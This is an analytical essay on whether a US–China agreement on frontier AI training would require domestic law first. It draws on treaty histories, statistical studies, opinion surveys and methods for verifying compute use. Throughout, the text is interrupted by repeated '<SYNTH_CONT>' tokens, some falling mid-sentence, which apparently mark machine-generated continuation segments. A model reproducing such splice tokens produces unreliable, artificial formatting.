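Other countries made climate treaties even though the United States had no climate law. Kyoto entered into force in 2005 without the United States. Paris entered into force in November 2016 with the United States as a member, although the Clean Power Plan was suspended at the time. The agreement has remained in force through both American withdrawals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the only other countries outside it are Iran, Libya and Yemen. The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, almost two years before the AIM Act.

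The climate precedent is less encouraging for frontier AI. Emissions cuts in Europe help the climate a little even if Americans make none, but a treaty on dangerous training runs would achieve much less without the country that has the leading developers. The US could join a Paris-style AI agreement, with binding reporting duties and voluntary limits on training, without new legislation, but a president who disliked it could withdraw as easily as from the Paris Agreement.

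An AI treaty between the United States and China would meet the first Byrd–Hagel condition. That could win over legislators who mainly fear losing to China. But if most opponents object to the cost of the limits, as Aklin and Mildenberger's account of climate politics would suggest, Chinese participation would change few votes.

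## When have treaties come first and domestic law followed?

The best test of whether regulation has to come first is a case in which a government binds itself by treaty with no domestic law in place and then passes one. The United States did not do this in the ozone or climate talks, but governments have done it, or something close to it, in treaties on drugs, wild birds, weapons and computer records.

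### Narcotics: a treaty as an argument for a law

In February 1909 delegates from 13 countries met in Shanghai to discuss the opium trade. The United States had proposed the meeting, although it had almost no federal drug law. A 1906 act made sellers list morphine, cocaine and some other drugs on medicine labels, but anyone could still buy them.

The historian David Musto, in *The History of Legislative Control Over Opium, Cocaine, and Their Derivatives*, writes that the State Department decided the country needed a law of its own before its delegates asked other governments to act. Congress banned imports of opium for smoking on 9 February, after the Shanghai meeting had begun. The British ambassador in Washington, James Bryce (1909), in *Mr. Bryce to Sir Edward Grey*, told London that he understood the law had been passed with the meeting in view. Musto calls it a face-saving measure, and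 nobody in the American delegation expected it to control drug use at home. Officials chose the simplest bill that could pass in time, and hostility to Chinese immigrants, whom Americans associated with smoking opium, helped it pass.

*This day in history the Shanghai Opium Commission 1909* (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2009) recounts that other governments also made reforms to have progress to report. The meeting could only make recommendations, so even a non-binding event can prompt some legislation if governments expect to be embarrassed there.

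That September the United States proposed a second conference with the power to write a treaty. Its invitation, the U.S. Department of State's *The Acting Secretary of State to the diplomatic officers* (1909), said that Congress might soon put all manufacture and distribution of medicinal opium and similar drugs under federal control. Hamilton Wright, the department's opium commissioner, drafted a bill to do this, and Representative David Foster introduced it in April 1910. It would have taxed every sale, required records of each, and punished even honest mistakes with fines of $500 to $5,000 and prison terms. Pharmacists and drug companies objected, and the bill died in March 1911 without a vote.

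Twelve countries signed the International Opium Convention at The Hague on 23 January 1912. It required its members to control opium, morphine and cocaine through their own laws, though Germany had made sure the duties on manufactured drugs were vague. Wright could now argue that the United States owed it to other countries to pass the law. In April 1913 Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan made a similar point in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the President*. He wrote that nearly all the countries concerned had improved their laws since the American campaign began, but the United States had taken no definitive step since February 1909.

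The House passed a new bill that summer, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it as the Harrison Act on 17 December 1914. Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, found that the act's supporters in Congress had talked more about the convention than about addiction at home.

The treaty was probably one of several reasons the bill passed. The Senate Committee on Finance's *Registration of Persons Dealing in Opium* (1914) adopted a House report which argued that the country would be bound to legislate even without a domestic need, and then called the domestic need "desperate". The United States, with 90 million people, was importing over 400,000 pounds of opium a year, while Germany, with 60 million, used about 17,000. Drug companies and pharmacists had also formed a joint body to negotiate with the government, which agreed to simplify the bill's record-keeping rules, lower its penalties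 and exempt medicines containing small amounts of narcotics. To win over southern Democrats, who feared federal interference in their states, Wright spread racist stories about Black cocaine users. The Foster bill had none of these advantages, so its failure doesn't prove that the later bill passed because of the treaty.

### "Four distinct stages"

By 1913, Norway, Sweden and Austria-Hungary were refusing to sign the opium convention. Norway and Sweden said they would need new legislation first, and Austria-Hungary said it had to bring its laws and the convention into line. A second conference at The Hague considered their objection that July. Wright, Bryce and Kollen's *Report to the Secretary of State on the Second International Opium Conference* says the delegates replied that signature, ratification, drafting laws and putting the convention into force were "four distinct stages", so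 the three governments could sign immediately. The delegates added that nearly all the countries that had already signed were in the same position.

The American delegates had an advantage in this argument because the House had just passed its drug bills unanimously. Wright and his colleagues reported that other governments took the vote as a pledge that the Senate would act. Wright was lobbying for the bills and may have exaggerated the effect, but the sequence resembles the parallel order because a pending bill supported an unfinished treaty.

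The convention still spread slowly. Germany had insisted that every country ratify it before it took effect. *The International Legal Environment*, by the Canadian Senate Special Committee on Illegal Drugs, describes this as an effective way to delay controls. A later compromise let willing countries go ahead in 1915, but only seven had done so by the end of the First World War. The victors then wrote the convention into the Treaty of Versailles, so that any country ratifying the peace treaty also accepted the drug controls.

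Britain therefore became bound in January 1920 and passed its Dangerous Drugs Act that August. Musto says Britain passed the act because of the treaty, not because it had a serious addiction problem. It had restricted cocaine and opium under emergency wartime rules since 1916, but had no equivalent peacetime law. The American case is weaker evidence, because the United States ratified the convention in 1913 but put it into effect only in 1915, after Wilson signed the Harrison Act.

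### Migratory birds: a treaty as a source of power

Wright had hoped the Hague Convention would also solve a constitutional problem. Most lawyers at the time thought the states, not Congress, had the power to police medicine and pharmacy. But the Constitution makes treaties superior to state law, so a statute that carried out a treaty might be able to go further than an ordinary one.

In *United States v. Jin Fuey Moy* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that Congress had passed the Harrison Act to carry out the opium convention and had only made it look like a tax. Prosecutors had charged a man with conspiring to put a dram of morphine into the hands of an addict who had not registered under the act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read the act narrowly, as a tax law, because Congress had labeled it a registration and taxing law, had not presented it as carrying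 out a treaty, and had included a provision that the convention did not require.

The treaty protecting migratory birds in the United States and Canada came before the laws that carried it out. Congress had put the birds under federal protection in March 1913, but federal courts in Arkansas and Kansas struck that law down in 1914 and 1915 because they thought control of wild game belonged to the states. The United States then signed a convention with Britain, which acted for Canada, on 16 August 1916, and it took effect that December. Canada passed its law in 1917. Congress followed on 3 July 1918 with an act whose title included the words "to give effect to the convention". Senator George McLean of Connecticut sponsored both the 1913 law and the 1918 act.

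In *United States v. Thompson* (1919), Jacob Trieber, the Arkansas judge who had struck down the earlier law, upheld its replacement, which placed much the same restrictions on hunters but implemented a treaty. Missouri took the question to the Supreme Court by suing Ray Holland, a federal game warden. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Holmes wrote for a seven-to-two majority that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out, even if it could not have passed them without one. The birds crossed national borders, and Holmes thought that only national action, together with another country, could protect them.

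For 19 months, the United States owed Britain a level of protection for the birds that it had no reliable law to provide. It then passed the law and kept the agreement. Unlike the ozone and climate cases, this is a counterexample, and it shows that American law doesn't always require regulation to come first. It is weaker evidence about a legislature that doesn't want to regulate, because Congress had already voted to protect the birds in 1913 but lacked the constitutional power.

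The Supreme Court has since made this route less certain. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such local crimes, so they did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers that it otherwise lacks. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that it can't, and Justice Samuel Alito would have limited the subjects that a treaty can cover.

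*Missouri v. Holland* therefore remains the law, but a statute that relies on it should state its scope clearly. An AI law may not need to rely on it, because the Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly since the late 1930s. That power almost certainly covers companies that sell AI models nationwide and train them in large commercial data centres. The obstacle to a federal AI law is getting enough votes in Congress, a problem the bird treaty did not face.

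### Biological weapons: a ban on what governments do

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The US programme had turned seven agents, including anthrax, into weapons since it began in 1943. Nixon could end it without a statute because the armed forces answer to the president. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, with the United States among its first members.

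Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised to give up these weapons and to prohibit anyone on their territory from making them. Britain passed a criminal law in February 1974, before the convention took effect. President George H. W. Bush did not sign the US law, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, until 22 May 1990, fifteen years after the United States became bound.

Hardly anyone seems to have opposed the act, which the Senate passed by voice vote and the House passed without objection. The delay more likely happened because nobody felt much need for the law. The main danger came from government programmes, and the president had already shut down the American one. Still, if a private laboratory had built a biological weapon in 1980, prosecutors would have badly needed the statute.

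The Soviet Union also joined in 1975 but secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

A Soviet criminal law would not have prevented this, because the state that would have enforced it was running the programme. In Putnam's terms the Soviet Union defected voluntarily, and a domestic law does little to prevent that. The convention had no inspectors, and a member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that American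 biotechnology companies' commercial secrets would be exposed.

### Chemical weapons: when inspectors visit private factories

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants as well as military sites. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so members must declare the factories that make or use these chemicals above certain amounts.

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate took more than four years to consent. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify on 31 October 1996, which meant the convention would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. Countries that joined late would miss the start of the new inspection agency. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States ratified it the next day without implementing legislation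 in place. The State Department usually waits for such legislation before ratifying, a practice that has kept the country out of the Basel Convention for decades.

What followed differed between the government and the private sector:

- The government declared its own chemical weapons and military facilities on time, in May 1997.
- American companies' declarations were due at the same time, but the government had no power to demand the information or to admit inspectors to private plants. The country did not submit a full set until 2000, three years late.

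Congress caused part of this delay for reasons unrelated to chemicals. Legislators attached the implementing act to a bill imposing sanctions over missile sales to Iran, and President Bill Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. Congress passed the act again that October as part of a large spending law. The rest was administrative. In June 1999, Clinton issued the executive order that assigned responsibilities, and the Commerce Department finished its rules for companies at the end of that year. Until inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000, inspectors could visit factories in Europe and Japan but not in the United States.

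The delay occurred even though the main chemical industry association had helped negotiate the convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. Its members had reasons to want the United States to join, including the convention's limits on trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. So an inspection system can be delayed even when the companies it covers support the treaty.

The act also contained limits that other countries had not agreed to. It let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Legislators writing a law after ratification can narrow what the government promised, and the treaty's other members can do little about it.

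Britain shows that the delay was avoidable. It passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and ratified in May, so its government had the power to collect information from companies a year before the convention took effect.

### Data protection: a treaty as a trade threat

On 28 January 1981 the Council of Europe opened for signature Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on personal data held in computers. Sweden, West Germany and France already had domestic laws by then. Sweden had passed the world's first national data protection law in 1973, and the other two had followed by 1978.

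Britain had no such law. Official committees had reported on privacy and computers in 1972 and 1978, and the second had recommended legislation, but governments had not acted. The convention generally prevented members from blocking data transfers to one another on privacy grounds, but it let them restrict transfers to non-members. British companies that processed data for foreign customers therefore stood to lose business if Britain did not join. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in July 1984, and Britain ratified the convention in August 1987.

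Ozone trade restrictions similarly pressed reluctant producers to join, but here the pressure fell on a country's legislature before the country was bound. Businesses that would normally resist a new regulator had a reason to accept one.

The convention also required each member to have the necessary domestic measures in place by the time the convention took effect for that country. Britain complied, but Spain did not. Spain ratified in January 1984 and became bound when the convention took effect in October 1985, but it didn't pass its first general data protection law until October 1992. Such a requirement doesn't work unless somebody checks that the law is in place before accepting a country's ratification.

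### What the dates have in common

Only some of these countries were already bound when they passed their laws, as the dates show.

| Country and subject | Treaty opened for signature | Country bound | National law passed | Timing of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, narcotics | January 1912 | 1915 | December 1914 | Just before it was bound |
| Britain, narcotics | January 1912 | January 1920 | August 1920 | 7 months after |
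| United States, migratory birds | August 1916 | December 1916 | July 1918 | 19 months after |
| United States, biological weapons | April 1972 | March 1975 | May 1990 | 15 years after |
| United States, chemical weapons | January 1993 | April 1997 | October 1998 | 18 months after |
| Britain, data protection | January 1981 | December 1987 | July 1984 | 3 years before |
| Spain, data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | October 1992 | 7 years after |

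A longer delay between a treaty and its domestic law doesn't necessarily do more harm. Fifteen years without a criminal law on biological weapons mattered less than eighteen months without one on chemical weapons, because the president could carry out the main biological obligation alone. The chemical convention depended on companies handing over information and admitting inspectors, which a government can't lawfully compel without a statute.

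Treaties also helped where people in the country already wanted the law and could use the treaty as leverage. Wright had a bill before the Hague Convention, McLean had already got a bird bill passed, and British committees had spent years studying data protection. This fits Putnam's account of the Bonn summit, where foreign pressure worked through factions that already favoured the policy. None of these cases shows a treaty creating support for regulation where there was none.

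This list has a selection problem because it includes only treaties that eventually led to laws. A fair count of attempts to put the agreement first would also include the Basel and Kyoto treaties, neither of which led to US legislation.

### Which of these would an AI agreement resemble?

Whether domestic law must come first depends on what the agreement covers. If the United States and China promised to keep AI out of certain military decisions, the obligation would fall on their own armed forces, as with biological weapons. The president could carry it out without Congress, so the lack of a domestic law would matter less than the difficulty of verifying the other side's compliance.

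An agreement that limited the training of frontier models would be more like the parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention that cover industry, because private companies do most of the training. The US government would need the power to demand records from developers and let inspectors into data centres, and a treaty would not normally provide that power by itself.

AI would be easier in some respects, because officials could collect declarations from a handful of frontier developers much more quickly than from the large and varied chemical industry. But most chemical companies had no interest in making weapons, and the convention imposed only some paperwork and trade limits on their ordinary products. A cap on frontier training would restrict the main product of the companies it covered, so they would have more reason to fight the implementing law. Inspectors would also visit sites that hold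 the companies' most valuable secrets.

A three-year delay would also do more harm with AI. Factories and stockpiles change slowly, so inspectors who arrived in 2000 could still learn most of what they would have learned in 1997. AI developers can train several generations of models in three years, so a cap that nobody could enforce until the third year might come too late to prevent much.

Governments could reduce this risk without legislating before they negotiate. They could sign an AI treaty, pass a law granting the inspection powers, and ratify only once those powers were in force, which is roughly what Britain did with chemical weapons. The treaty could require this sequence, as Convention 108 did, and have a body check each country's law before its membership takes effect. Legislators would then have a finished agreement to vote on, and no country would have promised its rivals inspections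 that it had no power to carry out.

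## What do statistical studies and survey experiments show about the order?

The history covers just over a dozen agreements, most of them well known because they went unusually well or badly. Statistical studies cover far more countries and treaties but record much less about each one. Some examine whether treaties lead to national laws, and others examine which countries ratify treaties and what the treaties then achieve. Surveys provide evidence on whether voters would accept limits on their own country if other countries refused them.

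### Do treaties lead to national laws?

*Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015) examines whether international events predict when countries pass climate laws. It covers 419 laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012. It estimates how the number of new laws a country passed each year changed after the Kyoto Protocol, after the country hosted the annual UN climate conference, and as other countries passed their own laws. The estimates control for domestic conditions such as income and democracy.

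The Kyoto Protocol seems to have led to more laws only where it set binding targets. Across the whole sample, countries passed fewer laws than expected in the four years after the protocol. Among the mostly rich countries with targets, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to rule out chance. In a simple comparison of averages, a gap opened a few years later and then closed.

| Period | New climate laws per year, countries with Kyoto targets | New climate laws per year, other countries |
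|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1998–2001 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2002–2005 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 2006–2009 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Only the gaps in 2002–2005 and 2006–2009 are statistically significant. They fit the treaty-first order, in which governments accept a binding target and then legislate to meet it. But rich countries might have passed more climate laws in those years anyway, and the first group includes the United States, which never ratified.

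Hosting a conference had a clearer effect. The estimate implies that hosts passed roughly twice as many laws as expected in the year of the conference and the two years after it. There was no similar rise in the two years before, so it is less likely that governments volunteered to host because they already had laws on the way. The 1909 Shanghai meeting on opium had a similar effect on Congress.

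Fankhauser and colleagues put most weight on a third result, that countries pass more climate laws when other countries already have them. Their method makes this hard to interpret. In any given year, the number of laws "elsewhere" differs between two countries only because their own totals differ. Once the model controls for the year, the result could partly reflect countries with few laws catching up. The data also count strong and weak laws equally and omit repeals, such as Canada's repeal of its Kyoto law in 2012.

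### Countries choose treaties they can keep

The same researchers dated Kyoto from its signing because earlier studies had found that ratification correlated with domestic lawmaking. Someone who thinks regulation has to come first could cite that correlation as evidence.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, caution against inferring too much from treaty compliance. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at their concerts than at those in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States similarly choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

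They were arguing against scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties and concluded that treaties need little enforcement. The same selection problem affects the question of order. If countries tend to join treaties that require what they already do, those with a domestic law will join more often even if they didn't need the law to join. Negotiators can also fit a treaty to existing law, as they did with the mercury convention.

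To deal with this, a researcher would have to compare treaties that ask for equally large changes. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. States have more to gain from cheating on deeper treaties. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each country expects two rounds of retaliation for cheating, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

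By this measure, a strict domestic law makes a later treaty shallower for the country that passed it, because that country already does most of what the treaty requires. That should make the treaty easier to ratify and comply with. But if every government signs only what its own law already requires, the treaty changes very little. A cap on training runs that slowed both American and Chinese developers would be deep for at least one of the two countries, even if the other had already passed a similar law.

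Many famous treaties were shallow. The SALT II arms agreement, for example, left room for a 50–70% increase in nuclear weapons. Downs and colleagues also put the Montreal Protocol in this group, arguing that most cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. That argument is hard to reconcile with the recovery in CFC production before the treaty.

A broader study of ratification gives less support to explanations based only on domestic conditions. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Koubi, Bernauer and colleagues, 2010) examined how 180 countries responded to 255 environmental treaties. Links with the international system had a stronger and more positive effect on ratification than domestic factors such as income and democracy. The exception was integration into the world economy, which made countries less cooperative. However, income and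 democracy are poor proxies for whether a country already had a law on the treaty's subject.

### What treaties achieve after all this effort

A government might pass a law, negotiate and ratify a treaty, and still get little from it. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a review of 224 quantitative studies. The review, which they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit overall for treaties on security, the environment, human rights and other subjects.

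Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the argument about depth and is discouraging for an AI agreement that would only require countries to share reports.

The studies also found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating may itself change how governments behave. If so, a country that waits to pass its own law before starting talks gives up some of the benefit. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing course, so the studies credit the treaty with changes that would have happened anyway.

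The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it doesn't directly apply to a deal between the United States and China. But it found signs that treaties negotiated by smaller groups work better, perhaps because fewer governments can weaken the text.

### Do voters insist that other countries act too?

Most people tell pollsters that their country should act on climate change even if other countries do less, although politicians often say that voters won't accept costly limits unless foreigners accept them too. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 survey that asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their country should do as much as possible on climate even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average 79% chose the first option, including 76% of Americans. In a World Bank poll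 of 16 countries, 86% wanted their own country to act whether or not the Copenhagen conference reached an agreement.

They also compiled nine American surveys from 2002 to 2013 that named particular countries. About 80% of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions regardless of what others did. About 9% wanted cuts only if developing countries such as China and India also made them, which was roughly the Senate's position in the Byrd–Hagel resolution. So a country's win-set can be much narrower than its polls suggest, because the people who have to approve an agreement aren't a random sample of the public. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view that domestic conflict over costs drives climate politics.

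A general question may fail to reveal people's willingness to adjust, so Tingley and Tomz asked 708 American adults what the United States should do in each of five scenarios, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. The researchers scored a large American cut as 100 and no change as 0.

- When other countries kept to current levels, the average score was 53.
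- It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones.
- It didn't fall when they burned more.

Fifty-five percent of respondents gave the same answer in every scenario, and 23% consistently followed what other countries did. Support therefore rose when other countries acted, but it didn't disappear when they failed to act. If the same pattern held in a closely divided legislature, the members who follow other countries could decide the vote, which would favour the parallel order.

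Three features of the study give reason to discount these results. Every respondent saw all five scenarios, so those who wanted to look principled could easily keep their answers consistent. Democrats made up 53% of the sample. Saying that a country should cut emissions also costs the respondent nothing. To check whether this mattered, the researchers used data from other experiments that stated a cost per household. Some respondents in those experiments preferred agreements with more countries, but the preference was no stronger when the cost was higher.

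### What Americans say about AI and China

No researchers appear to have asked Americans, in a published survey or experiment, whether they would support the same AI rule with and without a matching Chinese commitment. The closest experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

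Across all seven countries, proposals that favoured safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that favoured innovation. International rules had an advantage over national ones about a quarter as large, and it came from five of the countries. Of the other two, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and respondents were never told what other countries would do.

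Ordinary polls have asked about a related trade-off between AI safety and speed. Gallup found that 80% of American adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

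Support looks weaker when the question is about slowing down. In September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. In an older poll, America's New Majority Project asked the same people before and after they considered the threat of China leading in AI. The share who wanted the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%, though 50% still wanted limits.

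In all these questions, China carries on without limits. The answers show that many Americans would accept rules in that case, but not how many more would if China accepted rules too. Support for domestic rules may also be broader than support for international ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that they preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, while 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it. The two questions had different formats, so the gap is only suggestive.

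Researchers could run a better experiment cheaply. They could describe one rule, such as a licence for large training runs, and randomly tell some respondents that China had agreed to it, others that China had refused, and the rest nothing about China. If support in the three groups were 70%, 68% and 69%, respectively, Congress would gain few voters by waiting for a treaty. If it were 75%, 45% and 60%, the rule's supporters would do better to have a Chinese commitment before the vote. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, used experiments in ten countries to study how conditional climate pledges affect public opinion, and researchers could adapt their approach.

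Even a clear result would leave the politics uncertain, because large majorities already tell pollsters they want mandatory AI standards and Congress hasn't passed any.

### How far should a new law move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives a binding US–China agreement on frontier AI a 10% chance, and then Congress passes a frontier AI law. How much the forecast should rise depends on how much more likely the law was in futures with an agreement than in those without one.

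Imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 100 reach an agreement. If the law passes in 60% of those and in 30% of the other 900, it passes in 60 + 270 = 330 futures. An agreement follows in 60 of them, so the chance rises to about 18%. In symbols, where A is an agreement and L is the law:

P(A | L) = P(L | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(L | A) × P(A) + P(L | not A) × P(not A)]

Now suppose that a serious AI incident has caused widespread alarm, and Congress would probably have passed the law whatever happened with China. The law might pass in 70% of the futures with an agreement and 60% of those without. Of the 610 futures in which the law passes, 70 have an agreement, or about 11.5%. The incident itself may have made an agreement more likely, but the forecaster should already have included that in the 10%.

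| Assumption | Law passes if there is an agreement | Law passes if there is none | Chance of agreement after a law | Chance if no law passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law is a fairly good sign | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| An incident explains the law | 70% | 60% | 11.5% | 8% |
| A law is strictly required first | 100% | 30% | 27% | 0% |

The percentages are invented, but the last row shows that even someone who thinks an agreement strictly requires a domestic law should consider the agreement unlikely after the law passes, because other obstacles remain.

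These figures don't measure how much the law *causes* an agreement, and they depend on what the law requires. A reporting duty that developers hardly notice could pass under almost any circumstances, so it should barely change the forecast. A costly licensing law that passed without an incident to explain it would be much stronger evidence that Congress might accept limits in a treaty.

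## What powers at home would an AI commitment need?

Suppose the United States and China each promised that no company on their territory would start a training run above 10^26 FLOP without notice to the other government and an agreed evaluation. The evaluation might cover the developer's safety plans and its latest model before the run, then the new model at set points during it. This is milder than a cap, since developers that completed these steps could train at any scale. Even so, each government would need certain powers over private developers to keep the promise.

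### Five powers

1. Know who is training what. A government can't give notice of a run it hasn't heard about, and a developer could avoid attention by splitting a run among several cloud providers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a developer could in theory have disguised as 58 runs of 10^22. To catch this, officials would have to combine records from all the providers.
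2. Obtain information and inspect. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States had all relied on the compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical means of checking them. Officials therefore need access to logs, staff and data centres. American courts generally require a warrant when a business refuses an inspection, so a law would have to say how inspectors get one.
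3. Stop or limit a run. If a developer starts without notice and the government can only fine it months later, the other country will by then be facing a finished model.
4. Punish breaches. Suppose breaking the rule is worth $1 billion to a company, and it has a 20% chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $5 billion would deter it. If inspections raised that chance to 80%, a fine just above $1.25 billion would do.
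5. Share evidence with foreign verifiers. China wouldn't simply take Washington's word that an evaluation had happened. But the evidence might include code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which neither the developer nor the US government wants China to have. Officials need authority to disclose some of it and withhold the rest.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a worldwide halt to frontier development will eventually be necessary. They therefore call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development on demand. A government would need much of the same capability just to guarantee notice and testing.

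Some proposals build the international system on domestic law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that national regulators approve large training runs and collect usage reports from data centres, while an international agency monitors the regulators. Countries would need a certified regulatory system to import advanced chips, which is the treaty's main benefit, but they could still sign first and seek certification later.

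### What foreign governments could check without a regulator's help

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that governments could use satellites and other intelligence tools to detect large data centres in other countries, as well as unusual patterns in energy use, chip imports and payments. These tools are much worse at detecting software-level violations and anything deliberately concealed. A satellite image can't show whether the chips in a building are training a new model or serving customers, or whether anyone has evaluated a model.

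Stronger verification methods need access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance on its own once fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | What the monitored country has to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Use of approved chips and access to the logs |
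| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Installation in data centres |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether declared work adds up | Installation, and checks on a sample of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Legal protection for staff |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Nothing |

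Baker and colleagues say that only national intelligence may be feasible unilaterally. A government that wanted to cheat could obstruct the other five methods. But a government that wanted to comply might also fail, because without a statute it couldn't order a company to install a network tap. The other side might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

Inspectors would need access to a large share of a country's computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip performs 10^18 operations an hour, so that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days.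 To rule out a secret run there, inspectors must account for more than 116 million of them, or 54%. If the country has ten such centres that could train a model together, inspectors must account for more than 2,060 million chip-hours, or about 95% of the total. A voluntary scheme that left out one of the ten companies running those centres would fail, because that company's 216 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for the run.

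The chip supply is easier to control from outside. An exporting country can restrict sales under its own law, whatever the importing country's law says. It could also require chips to support location checks, in which servers at known locations send a chip messages and time its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

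These methods favour the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. China has no comparable leverage over American data centres. It would rely more on inspections and interviews to check American compliance, and therefore on what American law allowed its inspectors to do.

Better hardware could eventually reduce that dependence on domestic law. But many of the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature of the 20 that Ansari reviewed. Counters that reliably measure a chip's total training compute, for example, could take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Scher and Thiergart also think most verification methods need years of research, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. An agreement made in the next few years would therefore rely more on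 domestic law than one made in the mid-2030s.

Ansari recommends building governance in layers, starting with domestic regulation, then adding enforcement between pairs of countries, and finally a multilateral treaty. Ansari compares this with nuclear governance, which Ansari says began with US–Soviet agreements and later expanded into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That history doesn't support putting domestic regulation first, since it starts with international agreements. Ansari also wants governments to work on the international framework at the same time as domestic rules.

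### Does the US government already have these powers?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, claimed in August 2026 that the US government could require companies to "pace" frontier development with essentially no further preparation. The simplest option in its *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. A more lasting version would reserve perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies would have to publish.

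The proposal cites no statute to support this claim. It mentions the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to control the supply of computing power, and it acknowledges that some of its options, including an agency that could compel audits, might require action by Congress. The claim is more convincing as a practical point than a legal one, because a total pause is simple to describe and fairly simple to check.

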